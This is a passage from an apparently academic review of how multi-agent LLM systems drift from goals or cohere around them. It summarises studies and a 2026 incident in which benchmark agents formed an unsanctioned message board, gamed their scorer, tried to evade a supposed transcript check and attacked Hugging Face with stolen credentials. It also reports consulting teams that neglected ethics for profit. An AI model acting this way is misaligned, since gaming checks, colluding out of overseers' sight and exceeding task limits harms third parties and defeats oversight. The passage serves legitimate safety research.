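The paper's workflows and its observation windows of up to 18 months were simulated, according to the methods section. This is easy to miss because the discussion of limitations refers to data from "enterprise applications in financial services." The reported fall in task success from 87.3% to 50.6% and the 81.5% reduction in drift from Rath's three remedies combined also come from simulation. The small p-values for some of these results show only that the simulated groups differ, not that real ones would.

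Rath's measures could still be useful for studying real systems. One of them uses the mutual information between agents and task types to test whether each agent keeps doing the kind of task it started with. This would detect role drift even if no agent said anything out of character.

### Whether a composite drifts more than one agent

How much a system drifts depends on how easily it recovers as well as on how often it goes astray. Suppose that in each stretch of work, an agent that is pursuing its goal leaves it with probability *d*, and one that has left it returns with probability *r*. Over a long run, the share of time it spends off its goal settles at

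d / (d + r)

If both probabilities are 0.05, the agent is off its goal half the time. Raising *r* to 0.45 lowers this to 10%, even though the agent goes astray just as easily. This assumes that the probabilities stay constant, but the trading experiments suggest that, for a single agent with one unbroken history, recovery becomes harder as the record of pursuing another goal grows.

A team of agents could drift less than a single agent if it started agents afresh, repeated the original goal at each hand-off and let a reviewer reject work that departs from that goal. It could drift more if it passed on histories in which agents have already drifted, let agents talk without supervision or put a manager with the same weaknesses in charge. The evidence above shows that each of these choices can matter, but none of the experiments compares a team's drift with a single agent's under equal conditions.

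The trading simulation would suit such a comparison, because several agents could manage one portfolio and researchers could then score the composite as if it were one investor. Four arrangements would separate the main possibilities:

| Arrangement | What each agent reads |
|---|---|
| One agent throughout | Its own full history |
| One agent, replaced at intervals | The assigned goal and a written handover |
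| A team that shares everything | The assigned goal and the full histories of all its members |
| A team that shares reports | The assigned goal and short messages |

All four arrangements would use the same model, tools, number of tokens and pressure messages. Newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps of direct pressure, so the runs would have to be longer or the decisions harder. Otherwise, every arrangement might show no drift. In some runs, the researchers could also start with a weaker agent that drifts and then replace it, to measure how quickly each arrangement recovers.

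The score should allow negative values, so that random variation doesn't look like drift. The researchers should report the spread between repeated runs separately, because error-incoherence rises with run length in single models, and a wider spread around the same average isn't drift. If 20% of runs drifted in one arrangement and 50% in another, about 40 runs of each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

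If only the team that shares everything drifts more than the single agent, inherited histories are the likely cause, and developers could change what agents pass on. If both teams drift more, the cause is probably dividing the work. If the replaced agent and the team that shares reports both drift less than the agent with one unbroken history, fresh starts probably reduce drift, and developers could get that benefit without building a team.

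## What groups of agents pursue when they do hold together

A group of agents can pursue one goal for a long time even if its users didn't choose that goal. Premature consensus is a small example, in which the agents unite around a wrong answer. In 2026 researchers described two larger cases. In one, teams pursued a client's goal so closely that they neglected limits a single agent usually respected. In the other, agents formed a group without anyone organising them and pursued a goal of their own.

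### Teams that serve the client too well

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with teams running on the same model, using 12 tasks. In every task, a business goal conflicts with ethical conduct.

Ten of the tasks put the agents in a consulting firm, and each draws on a large enforcement action by a US federal agency. In one, a regional bank wants to expand and raise its profits. Countrywide Financial had tried to do the same through discriminatory lending, which led to a large settlement. The team's agents have roles such as research director, cost analyst or web-search intern, and they email one another until one of them writes the proposal. The single agent also receives the list of roles and must simulate the firm's discussions before writing, so role-playing alone can't explain a difference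 between its proposals and the team's. A language model graded each proposal on business value and on ethics. The ethics rubric was based on the constitution for Claude models published by Anthropic, where most of the researchers work.

In the other two tasks, a project manager divides a programming job among coders, who approve one another's work. One program recommends news articles to get as many views as possible, but the researchers gave false articles higher expected views. The other decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one. The researchers ran the finished programs and counted the false articles they recommended and the sepsis cases they missed, so these scores don't depend on a grader.

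All scores run from 0 to 1. The table shows the researchers' regression estimates of how far the teams scored above or below the single agent with two versions of Claude Opus.

| Setting | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

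With Opus 4.1, teams did better for the business and worse on ethics than single agents in all three settings. Part of the ethics gap in consulting comes from refusals, which earn a perfect ethics score and were more common among single agents. On the rubric's original scale of 1 to 7, single agents led by 2.92 points on ethics, or 2.27 without refusals. Human raters who did not know which system had written a proposal also preferred the single agents, scoring them 0.72 on average against 0.38 for the teams. The raters and the automatic grader agreed only moderately on individual proposals (a rank correlation of 0.57), so the direction of the gap is more certain than its size.

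The transcripts suggest how the teams came to disregard ethical concerns. Agents with broad roles raised these concerns, while agents assigned to financial projections or web searches did not consider them. The agents with narrow assignments ignored the others' emails and then stopped writing to them. Agents that refused to take part also dropped out of the correspondence, so the agent that wrote the proposal heard mostly from those that had cooperated. In one run of the news task, a coder proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation. Another coder, whose own algorithm was more balanced, reviewed the strategy and approved it.

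Losing information usually makes a team worse at its task, but here it also made the teams' behaviour easier to explain by a single goal. A single agent that saw the whole problem weighed the client's profit against other considerations, many of which the teams lost. The same loss of information that makes a team forget a customer's ban on word lists can therefore increase its goal coherence.

The effect depends on the model. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consulting organisations of 3 to 16 agents and found that their structure made little difference, but replacing Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 nearly closed the ethics gap between teams and single agents in two of the three settings. It also removed most of the teams' business advantage there. In the news task, Opus 4.5 behaved better both alone and in teams, and the gap stayed as large as before. Sonnet 4 showed large gaps, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-5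 mini showed no consistent one. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in teams, and GPT-5 mini's teams often failed to send emails in the right format.

### A group that nobody organised

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing took up a common project without the goal, structure or client that the consulting teams had. Many of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined how the agents behaved. They did so on behalf of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, a safety research group.

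OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other. ExploitGym's makers estimate that about 30–40% of its target programs can't be broken into in the required way. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help where other agents could read it. Within a few hours, over 50 agents were posting there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack.

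Each agent had its own task, but those with impossible tasks shared the problem of getting the automatic scorer to pass them. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the expected answer to any task. They then decided that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the answer. OpenAI wasn't running such a check, but most of what followed was an effort to get past it.

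The group developed a division of labour. One agent took over the notes of the agent that had started the board and became a coordinator, sending about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that traced back to the coordinator. Agents set up mailboxes and rules for pausing or vetoing actions, and some began signing messages cryptographically after one agent accidentally impersonated another. The rules didn't always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and went ahead when none replied.

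To find out why agents joined the attack, Wijk and colleagues had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 were looking for solutions or records of other runs, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. An agent could have several motives, but understanding the scorer was the main one for about 60. Wijk and colleagues conclude that understanding the scorer mattered more than stealing answers, though they had no time to check the classifications closely.

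### Signs of a goal in the group

Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, to gather information that only other agents could use. This is better evidence of a shared goal than the number of messages they exchanged, because an agent that cared only about its own score would have declined. One volunteer reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." But many of the volunteers had little to lose, because they had almost used up their budgets or thought that seeing a forbidden answer had already disqualified them. Another agent deleted its experiment minutes before submitting because it judged the risk to its own task too high.

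A goal attributed to a group should also predict what the group does next, and the goal of fooling the scorer does this fairly well. The coordinator hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the tests and sent agents to find out. When the agents found no connection, the coordinator seemed to lose interest in the attack, although its run ended soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget. Other agents had vaguer reasons, such as hoping to find something useful to post.

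Agents' scruples had little effect on the attack. Agents often recognised that it was outside their task, yet over 90% of the 533 who were already established on the board when it began took part. One agent called it malicious and stayed out. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but went on using stolen credentials. Ethical objections did stop one plan, when an agent asked the others for permission to email a dataset's owner under a research pretext.

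OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The group's goal nevertheless grew out of those tasks. The agents still aimed to receive a pass but dropped the condition that they earn it through the specified weakness. ChatDev's word game had the same defect on a small scale, since the program ran but violated the ban on a fixed list. Unlike ChatDev's agents, the agents in the Hugging Face incident knew about the condition and discussed it at length.

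The case can't show how often agents form such groups, because Wijk and colleagues studied only agents that had used the board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had started. About 95% of those involved ran on one internal research model and nearly all the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, so they shared a developer. They also all had the same kind of task. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* argued that giving agents impossible tasks is a well-known way to make them cheat, and that the benchmark itself was a significant cause.

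The investigators also couldn't query the main model, which OpenAI had shut down, so they couldn't rerun the tests with agents that had no way to communicate. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and they warn that its summaries may exaggerate how well the agents coordinated. The group did not achieve its aim, since it never found a general way past the scorer during the days the investigators studied. It held together until early on 12 July, when many runs stopped at once, including those of the attack's main coordinators.

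### Agents as copies

A simpler explanation for much of this unity is that agents running on one model may agree because they are copies. Hundreds of copies facing the same obstacle would tend to pursue the same goal even if they never communicated. Their coherence would then come from the individual agents, not from how they are organised.

Several details of the July incident fit this. Two agents invented mailboxes independently, about five hours apart. Agents often understood terse messages that seemed to lack the necessary context. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because the agents were instances of the same or similar models doing similar work. OpenAI researchers told Wijk's team that these models had tended to build improvised message boards since at least May, and one added that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. The agents may therefore have had both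 the wish to pass and the habit of cooperating before the incident.

The timing is harder to explain by shared training. The share of the board's agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours of one agent reporting a breakthrough. Copies that thought alike but didn't communicate would not have changed course together at that moment. Some of the group's experiments were also impossible for one agent, such as leaving a script that reported to the board after its author's run had ended. Shared training may explain why the agents were ready to join, but the messages determined what they joined and when.

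### Measuring whether a group is more than its members

Copies may even be bad at coordinating, because they tend to do the same thing at the same time. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) tested groups on a game they can't win that way. Ten agents each name a number, and the sum must equal a hidden target. They can't see one another's guesses, don't know the group's size, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

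Suppose the target is 437. If all ten agents say 43, the total is 430, which is too low. If they all then say 44, the total is 440, which is too high. Identical agents can go back and forth between 43 and 44 forever, because their total is always a multiple of ten. To win, seven must say 44 and three must say 43, but nobody tells them which agents should say which number.

Riedl's measure starts from how much the current guesses of two agents, A and B, reveal about their next guesses. It splits this information into four parts:

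information from A and B together = unique to A + unique to B + redundancy + synergy

Redundancy is the information an observer could get from either agent's guess alone. If A and B always move together, seeing one is as good as seeing both. Synergy is the information an observer can get only by seeing both. Suppose the two agents raise their guesses whenever one is above its equal share of the target and the other is below, and lower them otherwise. An observer can then predict the next move exactly from both agents' positions, but learns nothing about it from A's position alone.

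A second test considers the whole group. If *V* is the difference between the group's total and the target, and *X*ₖ is agent *k*'s guess, the score is

S = I(V now; V next) − Σₖ I(Xₖ now; V next)

A positive score means that the group's error gives more information about its next error than the members' guesses do when each guess's information is measured separately and then added up. Agents that duplicate one another lower the score, because the sum counts the same information several times.

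Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The first contained only the rules, the second added a persona for each agent with an occupation, personality and values, and the third also told agents to think about what other agents might do. Both tests showed some synergy under all three prompts. The evidence comes from pooling many groups, since only about 3.5% of groups passed the second test individually at the 5% level, fewer than expected by chance.

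The prompts differed in whether this synergy was related to the target. Riedl measured how well three agents' guesses together predicted the group's next error. With the plain prompt or personas alone, the guesses predicted it no better than chance. They clearly predicted it only in groups told to think about the other agents, whose members also settled into the most distinct roles. Even in those groups, adding a third agent's guesses to those of the best pair improved the prediction by almost nothing, so the coordination consisted mainly of agents aligning with a common signal.

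These groups did not win significantly more often than the others. Across all the groups, neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with both did better. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) interprets this as a balance between integration, which keeps agents on one goal, and differentiation, which keeps them from all doing the same thing. The experiment tested only one game, in which agents exchanged no messages, and had no lone agent for comparison.

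Every group in Riedl's main experiment consisted of copies of one model, so differences between models can't explain why only one prompt produced goal-directed coordination. The model's ability also mattered, because groups running on the small Llama model with 8 billion parameters largely failed to escape the back-and-forth. Shen and colleagues' results likewise show effects of both organisation and model. Arranging copies of Opus 4.1 as a firm lowered their ethics score by 0.483 compared with one copy working alone, but most of that drop disappeared with the better model.

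A plausible reading of the July incident is that shared training and shared obstacles gave the agents a common aim, while the board let them take different roles in pursuing it. The agents differed in important ways, because some had large budgets and could coordinate for days, while others were nearly finished and could be persuaded to try risky experiments.

The plan of action in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* addresses both sources, with changes to how OpenAI trains and audits its models and closer monitoring of the whole system. Monitoring messages would do little about an aim that agents share before they find one another. The aim may not be limited to OpenAI's models, since Wijk and colleagues note that other companies' agents have also built improvised message boards.
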